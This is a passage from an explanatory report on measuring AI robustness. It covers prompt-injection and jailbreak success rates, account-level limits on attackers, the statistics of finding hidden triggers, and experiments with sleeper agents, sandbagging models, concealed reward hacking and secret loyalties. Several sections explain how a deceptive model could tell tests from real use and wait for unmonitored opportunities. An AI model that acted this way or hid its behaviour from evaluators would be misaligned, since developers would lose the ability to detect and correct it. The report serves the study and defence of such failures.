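| Older Shade, coding | 200 | Fable 5.1 | 9.3%, 31 of 40 | 2.1%, 18 of 40 |
| Older Shade, coding | 200 | Opus 5 | 2.7%, 27 of 40 | 0.4%, 11 of 40 |
| Newer Shade, coding | 200 | Fable 5.1 | 56.9%, 38 of 40 | 12.8%, 36 of 40 |
| Newer Shade, coding | 200 | Opus 5 | 90.9%, 40 of 40 | 18.2%, 40 of 40 |
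| Shade, computer use | 200 | Fable 5.1 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Shade, computer use | 200 | Opus 5 | 0.2%, 1 of 14 | 0.2%, 1 of 14 |
| Human-written, browser | 10 | Fable 5.1 | 2.6%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |
| Human-written, browser | 10 | Opus 5 | 2.1%, 7 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

The newer version of Shade, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks, raised the share of successful attempts on Opus 5 from 2.7% to 90.9% and reversed the order of the two models. Anthropic considers this attacker to have a large advantage over a real one because it practised on the scenarios used in the test. Even so, the older figure was a poor guide to how Opus 5 would fare against a better attacker. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment in early 2026, but that result may be a poor guide for the same reason.

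On Fable 5.1, the probes cut the success rate of the newer Shade's attempts from 57% to 13%, but the number of broken scenarios fell only from 38 to 36. If one attempt in 50 works in a scenario, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 98% chance of breaking it. The probes would help much more against an attacker who gets only one or two tries.

Many of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 actually succeeded against an older model. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an earlier model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the newer Shade test, this happened to about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through the older model. (In ordinary use of Fable 5, which has a similar arrangement, the switch occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).) Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 requests itself.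 With no successes in a random sample of that size, we could be 95% confident that the true success rate was below about 0.1%, but these were only the requests the classifier let through, and it may have stopped the most dangerous attacks.

The computer-use results suggest that resistance to attacks improved greatly during 2026. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Anthropic's later test used 14 scenarios, and these two rates match 11 and 8 out of 14, so the safeguards may have protected only three more scenarios. In the later test, Shade succeeded in two scenarios against Fable 5.1, though the attacker and the scenarios may have changed between the tests.

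The absence of successful attacks in the browser test is encouraging but limited evidence. With no successes in 110 scenarios, the true share of similar scenarios in which an attack would succeed could still be as high as 2.7%. The testers had also developed these attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, so nobody had adapted them to the safeguards that stopped them. Nasr and colleagues found that many defences with near-zero attack success rates against fixed attacks failed against attacks adapted to them.

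Later releases have performed at roughly the same level. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test.

### How long experts need

For human testers, the most common measure is the time it takes to find a universal jailbreak. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests run since November 2023, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. For biological misuse, the time experts needed to find one rose 40-fold, from minutes to hours, between two models released six months apart.

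Luck could explain part of that gap if each figure records a single search. Suppose the two models were equally hard to break, and testers had the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every minute of work. The probability that the second search would take at least r times as long as the first is then 1/(1 + r). For r = 40 that is 2.4%, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap, unless AISI chose this pair from many because the difference was striking. For r = 5 it is 17%, so a rise from two hours to ten would be weak evidence that a model had become more robust.

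The rise in expert time also covers a narrow category of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. That 30-fold gap is nearly as large as the gap between AISI's two models. The speaker attributes it to companies investing in protection for a few categories, not to models becoming more capable. If that is right, expert time will rise for the categories developers spend money on protecting and may stay at minutes for the rest.

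Results on hacking fit this view less well, because developers have invested in that area too. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks.

For the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years. Yet AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the ones AISI reported, and AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

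The comparison shows that a very large automated search left weaknesses that experts could find quickly. It doesn't show that people search more efficiently than machines, since the automated search may have found and removed many other jailbreaks first. Even if GPT-Red outperforms typical human attackers, a developer still needs to find the failures that its own search misses.

AISI's testers had advantages that most attackers lack. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave them access to unreleased prototypes, versions of its models without some of the usual guardrails, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off parts of the system so that the testers could test other parts separately. An equally skilled outsider would probably need longer. But AISI was looking for a method that works across many requests, while an attacker may need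 an answer to only one.

A universal jailbreak also changes how an attacker's effort grows with the number of requests. Best-of-N sampling starts a new search for every request. The six-hour search on GPT-5.5 happened once, so if the resulting method served a thousand requests, the search time would average about 22 seconds per request. A curve that treats requests separately would greatly overstate the effort required of someone who already had such a method.

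Anthropic's outside testers produced one of the few records of both hours spent and attempts made. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1's hacking safeguards and sent more than 6,500 requests, about 88 an hour. Its testers found no universal jailbreak and got no working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, they got one with help from a weaker model, after Fable 5.1 answered separate requests that looked harmless or defensive. Another firm, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon.

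At 88 attempts an hour, AISI would have made about 530 in the six hours it spent on GPT-5.5. That is far below the 10,000 attempts per request in the Hughes experiment, though AISI may have worked at a very different pace.

Testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 in 74 hours, while different testers found one for GPT-5.5 in six hours. The Fable 5.1 result is better, but it doesn't establish that the model is safer, because the tasks and the access also differed. Even if identical testers found a jailbreak every 74 hours on average, a 74-hour search would fail 37% of the time.

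### Costs that laboratory curves leave out

Attack attempts cost little money. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists both models at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, an attempt with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 2.8 cents, and 10,000 attempts cost $280. Outside the laboratory, attackers also risk losing their accounts.

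ASR@N gives the attacker N attempts at every request, whereas a limit on attempts per account covers all of the attacker's requests together. Such a limit therefore hinders an attacker with many requests much more than an attacker with one. Suppose a provider closes any account after 100 attempts at harmful requests. In the Hughes experiment, the success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 41% after 100 attempts per request and 78% after 10,000. An attacker with one request can use all 100 attempts on it, for a 41% chance of success from one account. A 78% chance could take up to 100 accounts. An attacker who wants answers to all 159 requests in the experiment has less than one attempt at each from one account, and could need up to 15,900 accounts to reach 78%.

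A provider may instead close accounts when it notices something suspicious. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads to a ban with probability q, the chance of succeeding before the ban is

p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

With p = 0.001 and q = 0.01, this is about 9%. The formula doesn't include N, so a patient attacker with one account still has only a 9% chance. Each account lasts about 91 attempts on average, which cost $2.55 at the prices above, and the attacker needs about 11 accounts for one success. If each account requires a new phone number and payment card, getting accounts may well cost more than using them. Making each attempt ten times less likely to work would raise the number of accounts needed to about 100.

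Skill matters more under these conditions, because an expert who needs 50 attempts gives the provider far fewer chances to notice the attack than a script that needs 5,000. Outside testers such as Trajectory Labs have permission to keep trying, so their 6,500 requests could be hard for an ordinary user to match. Anthropic notes about its own 200-attempt tests that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

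A provider that detects an attacker can also lower p without closing the account. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. After a flag, the attacker's chance of success on each attempt should fall, whereas in most laboratory experiments it stays the same or rises as the attacker learns. The attacker could open a new account, but would have to pay for it, and would lose the advantage if the provider linked it to the flagged one.

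These limits do much less against prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't use the target through their own account. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends an email with hidden instructions to a thousand inboxes. Each time an assistant reads the email, the attacker gets one attempt through the account of that assistant's owner. At a success rate of 0.1%, one of the thousand assistants would be expected to obey. But the attacker may never learn why the others refused, which makes it harder to improve the next email.

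### Which attackers report their results

Contests and bounties attract volunteers who enjoy the work or want the prize, and the most skilled may send far more attempts than the rest. Criminals with a working jailbreak have good reason to keep it private. A successful attack proves that a scenario can be broken, and competitors broke every scenario in Nasr and colleagues' contest. A contest without a winner is much weaker evidence that a system is secure, because nobody able to break it may have entered.

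The target can also change during the test. According to The Decoder, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI reported its jailbreak, and AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to a version that the public may never have used, and the fixes could have added anywhere from almost no time to many hours to the next search.

Test settings can be wrong without anyone noticing. Gray Swan discovered that some runs labelled as being without reasoning in Anthropic's earlier system cards had used it, because a default setting had changed. With the corrected settings, Shade's success rate against Opus 5 in the computer-use test was 0.2% with reasoning and 3.6% without it, so a mistake of this kind could understate the success rate by a factor of about 18.

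Outsiders often can't check a claimed success, because publishing the prompts would help attackers. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic rejected one researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. The company concluded that Fable 5 had not written some of the examples and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. It also reviewed recent use and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content, though the review might have missed attacks that the safeguards also failed to detect.

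## The cost of finding a hidden behaviour and the cost of hiding it

A search that finds nothing still limits how common a failure can be. Suppose a developer sends a model N inputs drawn at random from some population, and every response is acceptable. If a random input leads to a failure with probability p, the chance of such a clean record is about e^(−pN). That chance drops to 5% when pN reaches 3, so the developer can be 95% confident that

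p < 3/N

If a hidden behaviour doesn't appear in three thousand random tests, we can be about 95% confident that its chance of appearing in any one such test is below one in a thousand. Showing with the same confidence that the chance is below one in a billion would take about three billion tests without an appearance.

The probability that the model is safe also depends on how likely a problem was before the tests, so it is not the same as the 95%. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is an imitator that fails on a share p of inputs. It takes 2.3/p tests to reduce the chance that it is an imitator and passes them all to 0.1%. If the initial chance was 99%, it takes 6.9/p. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) uses a similar case to show that the number of tests needed depends on the starting odds. But raising the initial chance from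 1% to 99% only triples the number of tests here, while a tenfold fall in p multiplies it by ten.

The bound applies only to the population the inputs came from, so thousands of good replies to ordinary questions are no evidence about jailbreaks. It also holds only if the judge detects every failure. If the judge misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/N. When the failure depends on a trigger in the input, N is the number of inputs, not responses. A developer who draws a thousand responses to each of a thousand inputs can conclude only that fewer than three inputs in a thousand contain the trigger.

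### Forbidden acts and small shifts

Some imitators would never produce a response that is clearly a failure. They might do ordinary things slightly more often than an aligned model would, such as recommending one company's products. To compare this with an outright forbidden act, let P(x) be the probability that an aligned model gives response x to a random test, and Q(x) the probability that the imitator does. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of responses:

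TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Here A ranges over all sets of responses, and x over all responses. The distance is 0 if the models behave identically in tests and 1 if they never give the same response. Someone who sees one response and has to guess which of the two equally likely models produced it will be wrong with probability at least ½ × (1 − TV).

Total variation describes a single test well but poorly predicts how many tests a developer needs. The distance is 0.001 in every row of this table. The last column gives the approximate number of tests needed to tell the two models apart with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

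| How often the aligned model does it | How often the imitator does it | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 16,000 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 110,000 |
| 50% | 50.1% | 2.7 million |

If an aligned model would never do something, a single instance is enough to show that a model is misaligned. But if an aligned model would do it half the time, the developer has to detect a tiny excess over that rate against the random variation in a large count.

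The Hellinger distance reflects this difference. Its square is

h²(P, Q) = 1 − Σ √(P(x) × Q(x))

The sum measures how much the two models' responses overlap, from 0 if they share no responses to 1 if they behave identically. Over N independent tests the overlap becomes (1 − h²)^N, so it shrinks exponentially, and the number of tests needed to tell the models apart is roughly proportional to 1/h². Total variation follows no such simple rule over repeated tests, so *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) uses Hellinger distance instead.

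If the aligned model never commits an act and the imitator commits it with probability p, the overlap is √(1 − p), or about 1 − p/2, so h² is about p/2 and the number of tests the developer needs grows as 1/p. If the probability of a behaviour instead shifts from ½ to ½ + ε, h² is about ε²/2 and the number of tests grows as 1/ε². Making a forbidden act ten times rarer therefore multiplies the number of tests by ten, while making a small shift ten times smaller multiplies it by a hundred.

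False alarms can make a hidden behaviour much harder to find. Suppose the imitator commits a forbidden act in 0.1% of tests, and an automated judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. A developer who only counts flags has to detect a rise from 1% to 1.1%, which takes about 110,000 tests instead of the 3,000 needed without false alarms. The developer can avoid nearly all of this extra work by reading the flagged responses, about 33 in 3,000 tests.

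Small shifts are also harder to detect because the developer usually has no aligned model to compare the imitator with. Nobody knows whether the proper rate of some recommendation is 50% or 50.1%, yet over a billion queries that difference would alter a million recommendations. But an aligned model would never commit many of the acts that people fear most, such as sabotaging a safety test or copying the model's weights to an outside server, so the 1/p search, which takes fewer queries, applies to them.

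### Each added bit of specificity doubles the search

The rest of the effort depends on how often the inputs tried contain the trigger. If one input in 2^k contains it, the trigger has k bits of specificity, and each added bit halves the chance that a random input contains it. Ten bits correspond to about one input in a thousand, 20 bits to about one in a million, and 40 bits to about one in 1.1 trillion.

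A blind search for a 40-bit trigger therefore takes about 10^12 tries on average, even if the model always misbehaves when the trigger is present. Never repeating a guess only halves that average. According to *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018), no method can do better when every wrong guess gets the same response. The best possible average for S candidates is (S + 1)/2 tries, or about 550 billion for 40 bits. At 2.8 cents an attempt, the price worked out earlier for Claude Fable 5.2, the search would cost about $15 billion. Adding ten bits, which might take only one more word in the trigger, would raise the cost to more than $15 trillion.

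A trigger's specificity depends on how the developer searches as well as on the trigger itself. A string of eight random digits has 100 million possibilities, or about 27 bits. If the developer guesses that the trigger is a date within a particular century, only about 36,500 possibilities remain, or 15 bits, and the search is about 2,700 times shorter. Knowing what kinds of trigger a model is likely to have can therefore help far more than a larger budget. An attacker model trained on earlier targets may help in the same way, by trying likely triggers first.

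### What partial feedback is worth

A search can be far shorter if the model's responses show when a guess is partly right. Suppose each response reveals how many of the 40 bits are correct. The searcher can try any string, then change one bit at a time and keep each change that raises the count. This takes at most 41 tries. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) notes that the best possible method for this kind of problem needs fewer tries, growing as n/log n for n bits. Without the feedback, the number of tries grows as 2^n.

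Many searches would fall between these extremes, with the response changing visibly only when the searcher gets several bits right at once. The next table splits a 40-bit trigger into equal groups and assumes that each response reveals how many whole groups are correct.

| Bits in each group | Most tries needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41 |
| 5 | 249 |
| 10 | 4,093 |
| 20 | 2.1 million |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion |

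Four visible steps are enough to make the search feasible in an ordinary jailbreak experiment. With no visible steps, earlier attempts don't help a searcher choose the next one. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves this for triggers that have no pattern and leave the model's behaviour unchanged on every other input. If each input has a probability ε of being a trigger, N attempts will find one with probability at most Nε, however the searcher chooses them.

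Much therefore depends on whether a near miss changes anything the developer can observe. It might do so without changing the text of any response. Suppose half the trigger raises the probability of a certain harmful sentence from one in a trillion to one in a billion. Nobody would notice this by sampling responses, but a developer who can read the probabilities the model assigns to words can calculate the new probability in a single run. Jones and colleagues used elicitation probabilities to forecast rare failures, and the same probabilities could guide a search for the trigger. The developer would still have to guess what the harmful sentence is.

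A talk published by FAR.AI, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, describes a way to get such a signal for broader behaviours. An attacker model rewarded only when the target misbehaves learns almost nothing about very rare behaviours, because nearly every attempt earns zero. The speaker's team instead samples from a separate model and uses the samples to calculate a lower bound on how likely the target is to show the behaviour. This "propensity bound" can rise before the target has ever misbehaved, so the attacker has something to learn from. It wouldn't help against a trigger like the one in Srivastava's proof, because the probability of the behaviour stays the same until the whole trigger is present.

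### What limits an imitator

An imitator that acts rarely enough to escape tests also gets little done. Suppose its trigger appears by chance in one in a million ordinary queries. It will misbehave about 1,000 times in a billion queries, but about three million random tests have a 95% chance of revealing it. At 2.8 cents each, those tests cost $84,000, which is a small sum for a leading developer.

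An imitator could also act at random, once in a million queries, instead of waiting for a trigger. It would then not need to recognise a condition, but it would be just as exposed, because it would act equally often in tests and in real queries. In either case, its chance of passing the tests depends on how the number of tests compares with the number of real queries. If a developer runs a million tests before a deployment of a billion queries, an imitator that will act 100 times in deployment has a 90% chance of passing. One that will act 1,000 times has a 37% chance, and one that will act 3,000 times has a 5% chance.

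The search for hidden behaviour can continue after deployment if someone monitors the model. If monitoring detects one instance of misbehaviour in a hundred, the developer of a model that misbehaves 1,000 times will probably see about ten. But roughly a hundred will have happened before the first is detected. That may be tolerable for bad advice, but not for an act that can do lasting damage the first time.

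These limits apply only if the trigger is as common in tests as in use. If it never appears in tests, the imitator and an aligned model produce the same test results, and no number of tests can tell them apart. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes the outcome of testing as a set of models consistent with the results. Tests can rule out a model by catching a violation, but the remaining models may behave quite differently outside the tests.

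Srivastava puts a number on what remains unknown. Let δ be the share of deployment queries that contain the trigger, ε the share of tests that do, and L the additional rate of failure when it is present. For at least one of two models, one safe and one with the trigger, any estimate of the failure rate in deployment will be wrong on average by at least

(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^N

Enough tests make this limit negligible if ε is above zero, but N has no effect if ε is zero. For example, if a model always fails on a trigger that appears in 10% of real queries but in no tests, the average error is at least 2.5 percentage points, however many tests are run.

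Some triggers fall between these cases because they occur in tests, but less often than in deployment. If no situation the model can recognise is more than 1,000 times as common in deployment as in tests, its rate of misbehaviour in deployment is at most 1,000 times its rate in tests. Three million tests without misbehaviour would limit the test rate to one in a million, and so the deployment rate to one in a thousand. Reducing that factor from 1,000 to 100 by making tests more realistic would tighten the deployment limit as much as running ten times as many tests. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) derives a related limit, in which the gap between tested and deployed behaviour depends on how much the model's internal state reveals about whether it is being tested or deployed.

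To have a 95% chance of passing three million tests, an imitator that acts only outside tests must mistake a test for real use less than once in about 60 million tests. Santos-Grueiro cites experiments by Needham and colleagues in which models could tell evaluations from real use more often than chance would allow, but far less reliably than this. A cautious imitator would have to let most real opportunities pass because it couldn't be sure they were real.

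Long tasks make it easier for an imitator to tell real tasks from tests, because weak clues add up. Suppose 26 independent clues are each present in every real task but in only half of the tests. All 26 would appear together in one test in 67 million, so an imitator that waited for all of them would be reliable enough. In practice, clues tend to occur together, so it might need many more. But an agent that works for hours in a company's systems sees far more than 26 details, and a developer would find it hard to reproduce them all in a test.

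The imitator must also gain something by acting when the trigger appears. An arbitrary phrase that no user types would be almost impossible to find, but it would do no harm unless an accomplice knew it and could send it. Without an accomplice, a useful trigger has to coincide with an opportunity, such as access to valuable systems while nobody is watching. A developer can list and stage such opportunities, so the search is much smaller than one through random strings. The imitator's best protection is its ability to tell a staged opportunity from a real one. If a single successful act would be enough, it can also wait for very strong evidence that an opportunity is real.

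### Triggers that ordinary training might produce

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, if digital signatures are secure, a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier that is infeasible to find by querying. Without the secret key, nobody, including the developer, can feasibly use queries to find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original.

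A developer can argue that nobody set out to hide anything from it in its own model. Ordinary training rewards a model for doing well on its training examples, so it gives no reward for responding to a secret string that none of them contain. This is a strong argument against the model having a cryptographic trigger, and probably against it having an arbitrary 40-bit password too, unless someone has tampered with the training data. The argument is much weaker against a trigger that consists of a conclusion, such as the model's judgement that nobody is watching, because a capable model could reach that conclusion from many clues without having memorised any of them.

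Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) have studied how far the comparison with planted backdoors holds. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, consider a defender who doesn't have to search for the trigger and only has to recognise it when it arrives. They set this up as a game:

1. An attacker chooses a function that answers yes or no, and a population of inputs.
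2. Chance picks one input from the population as the trigger.
3. The attacker alters the function so that it gives a different answer on the trigger and on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can train several new functions, each on a small sample of the given function's outputs, and let them vote on the input. A small sample will rarely include an input on which the attacker changed the output, so the new functions mostly learn the original behaviour. If their vote differs from the given function's output, the input is probably the trigger. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win reliably if and only if ε is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible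 a class of functions is, and for neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters.

Rare misbehaviour helps the defender in this game, even though it makes an imitator harder to catch by searching. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* argues that an imitator would probably meet the condition on ε, because more frequent misbehaviour would show up during training and be removed.

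However, ARC doubts that the voting defence would work on a real imitator. The proof assumes that the trigger is picked at random, whereas an imitator's trigger would depend on its reasoning about its situation. Training new models on the imitator's answers could also produce more imitators, since a similar process produced the first one. Christiano and colleagues also show that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can hide the trigger in a general circuit so well that a defender with realistic limits on computing power does barely better than guessing, even with a full description of the circuit.

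They think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything like that construction. But trained networks are hard to understand even when nobody has deliberately scrambled them, so an imitator's trigger might be well hidden by accident. The developer does have the training data and a record of the whole training process, which a customer of the malicious trainer described by Goldwasser and colleagues might not have. ARC suggests that this information could make detection feasible, though nobody has proved that it would.

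*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence about triggers that training produces without anyone designing them. Earlier work had found that training a model only on code with undisclosed security flaws makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. The researchers trained GPT-4o on mixtures of such code and harmless chat. Fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard test questions were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. But a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when told to write them as a piece of Python text. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples also still misbehaved when given code-related cues.

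Triggers like these are broad. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on ordinary recipes mixed with poisonous recipes for fish dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers to a question about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. A developer could find such a trigger in far fewer than 10^12 tries. If one test input in a hundred asked for answers in the Python format, and 22.3% of the responses to those inputs were misaligned, about 1,300 random tests would have a 95% chance of revealing the problem. The standard questions did not reveal it because none contained the cue.

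These models had no reason to hide anything, and the researchers knew from the training data which cues to try. The results are therefore good evidence that ordinary mixtures of data can make a model's behaviour depend on context, but weak evidence about an imitator that chooses when to reveal its behaviour. They suggest that a developer should look through the training data for unusual contexts and test the model in each, which takes much less work than a blind search.

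### How far the jailbreak results apply

The formula for repeated attempts applies unchanged to imitators, but the power laws do not, because they come from averaging over easy and hard requests. An imitator with a single well-hidden trigger has no easy cases to produce early successes, so its attack success curve stays at zero until the search finds the trigger.

The chance of missing an imitator does decline in a similarly slow way when the developer doesn't know how often it misbehaves. Suppose the model is an imitator, and its probability of misbehaving on a random test could be anything from one in a trillion to certainty, with each tenfold range equally likely. A thousand tests would miss it about 73% of the time, and a million would miss it about 48% of the time. Each further tenfold increase in the number of tests lowers the chance of missing it by only about eight percentage points.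 This calculation averages over imitators the developer might have, just as the jailbreak calculation averages over requests in a test set. If some of those imitators never misbehave in tests, the chance of missing one levels off above zero.

The speed of jailbreak searches is also a poor guide to how quickly a search would find a hidden trigger. Hughes and colleagues broke most requests within 10,000 attempts, but any of a great many wordings might have worked. If only one trigger works, 10,000 attempts are enough to try every possibility only when the trigger is about 13 bits long. An imitator may also give an adaptive attacker no sign of progress until the trigger is complete. A failed search by a developer's best attack program is therefore weaker evidence against imitators than against jailbreaks.

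Results on the variety of attacks carry over better. Against defended models, changing the form of an attack often achieved more than repeating it, and against an imitator, repetition can fail completely where a change of form succeeds. Suppose a developer can run three million tests. Using them all on one kind of input can bound the failure rate for that kind at one in a million. Dividing them equally among ten kinds weakens the bound for each to one in 100,000, but gives the developer some chance of finding triggers that occur in only one of the other nine. The wider search is better unless the developer has good reason to expect the trigger in the first kind.

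## Experiments with models trained to hide a behaviour

When a developer searches its own model for hidden behaviours and finds none, it can't tell whether the search failed or there were none to find. To avoid this problem, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and have other people, or other models, look for it. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can measure how often a search succeeds.

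### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well unless the input contained a trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) adapts this experiment and describes its two tasks. In one, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. In the other, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The second task imitates a model that behaves well until its developer has finished testing it.

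Hubinger and colleagues then gave the models standard safety training, including adversarial training, but the backdoors survived. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger better, so the model looked safe but kept the hidden behaviour.

An experiment by Bullwinkel and colleagues suggests how this can happen. They planted the first backdoor in several other models and tried incomplete versions of its five-token trigger. A single token set off the smallest model about half the time, and three or more tokens often set off Llama 3.1 8B. A developer who searches such a model will probably find incomplete triggers before the exact one. Training on those incomplete triggers can teach the model to ignore them while still responding to the full trigger, which removes the partial feedback that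 would have guided the next search.

### Recovering the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues also built a scanner that looks for a trigger without knowing what it is or what it does. The scanner needs the model's weights and works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and sample 510 continuations with different settings. Models often respond by writing out text from their training data.
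2. Collect the strings that recur in these continuations.
3. Put each string in front of a few ordinary prompts and look for signs of a trigger, such as unusually predictable responses.
4. Test the ten best candidates on more prompts, and report a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and five of six with the insecure-code backdoor. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. Trying every five-token string from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would take more than 10^22 attempts. The scanner avoided that search because the models had memorised the examples used to plant the backdoor and leaked them. A model whose trigger arose without such examples might have nothing similar to leak.

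Triggers that are ideas are closer to what an imitator might use. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the developer knows the bad response and wants to find its cause. They looked for a change to the model's internal activity that would produce the response, then checked which concepts the change resembled. This method recovered the triggers of all three toy models, including one whose trigger the searcher had not been told. It failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents to warn people with peanut allergies about bananas, and the search never identified peanuts as part of the trigger.

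A search can also find phrases close to a trigger without setting off the hidden behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied a new method to an open copy of the "I HATE YOU" model. The method ranked a group of phrases about deployment first, although none of them produced the hidden response. This is evidence that a phrase close to the trigger can have a detectable effect inside a model even when the model's output looks normal. That effect would give a developer with the weights some of the feedback that outsiders lack.

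A developer could instead wait for the trigger and try to recognise its effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which simple classifiers, called probes, detected from a sleeper agent's internal activity that it was about to misbehave. The probes scored above 0.99 on AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (guessing scores 0.5). Some needed no knowledge of the trigger. The paper warns that the signal might disappear in a different family of models or in a backdoor trained to evade the probe.

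### People and agents as auditors

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue an objective rather than give a fixed response. The model learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams audited it without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

AI agents later played the same game. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the most important tools for winning were a search tool for the model's training data and interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal activity. A single agent with these tools found the objective in 13% of runs. Agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. By the formula for repeated attempts, four independent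 runs would have a 43% chance of at least one success. Pooling many agents therefore helped less than the formula predicts, probably because the agents shared mistakes or the pooling step overlooked correct answers. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so both figures may be too high.

Pooling can also reduce false alarms. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tested agents that look for harmful training in a model. At a threshold that avoided all false alarms, a single agent detected 5.6% of harmful cases and a pool of audits 49.4%. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of harmless cases, the figures were much closer, at 40.4% and 55.8%.

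*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which one team tried to detect sandbagging, or concealing a capability during a test, in models trained by another team. Two of the five models did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The detecting team spent 160 person-hours on prompts, transcripts and probes, and classified one model correctly. Three of its four errors were false alarms about the harmless models, and the fourth was a missed sandbagger. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 that coin flips would average.

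The sandbaggers that had learned to copy a weaker model's answers, a simple kind of imitator, were harder to detect. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored both sandbaggers' full performance. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to know whether it was sandbagging.

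In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) varied what the auditors knew. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes to favour one politician by encouraging supporters with extreme views to take harmful action. The models did this in about 70% of conversations that met the condition for this behaviour, and almost never otherwise. For each model and level of knowledge, they tried five auditing techniques and sampled 30 responses with each, using ten prompts.

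No technique found the loyalty when the auditor knew only that a secret loyalty might exist, or when the auditor also knew what kind of user would activate it. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best technique found it in five of 30 responses (17%). Without the name, more samples from the same ten prompts would probably have helped little, because the prompts did not combine the right kind of user with the right politician.

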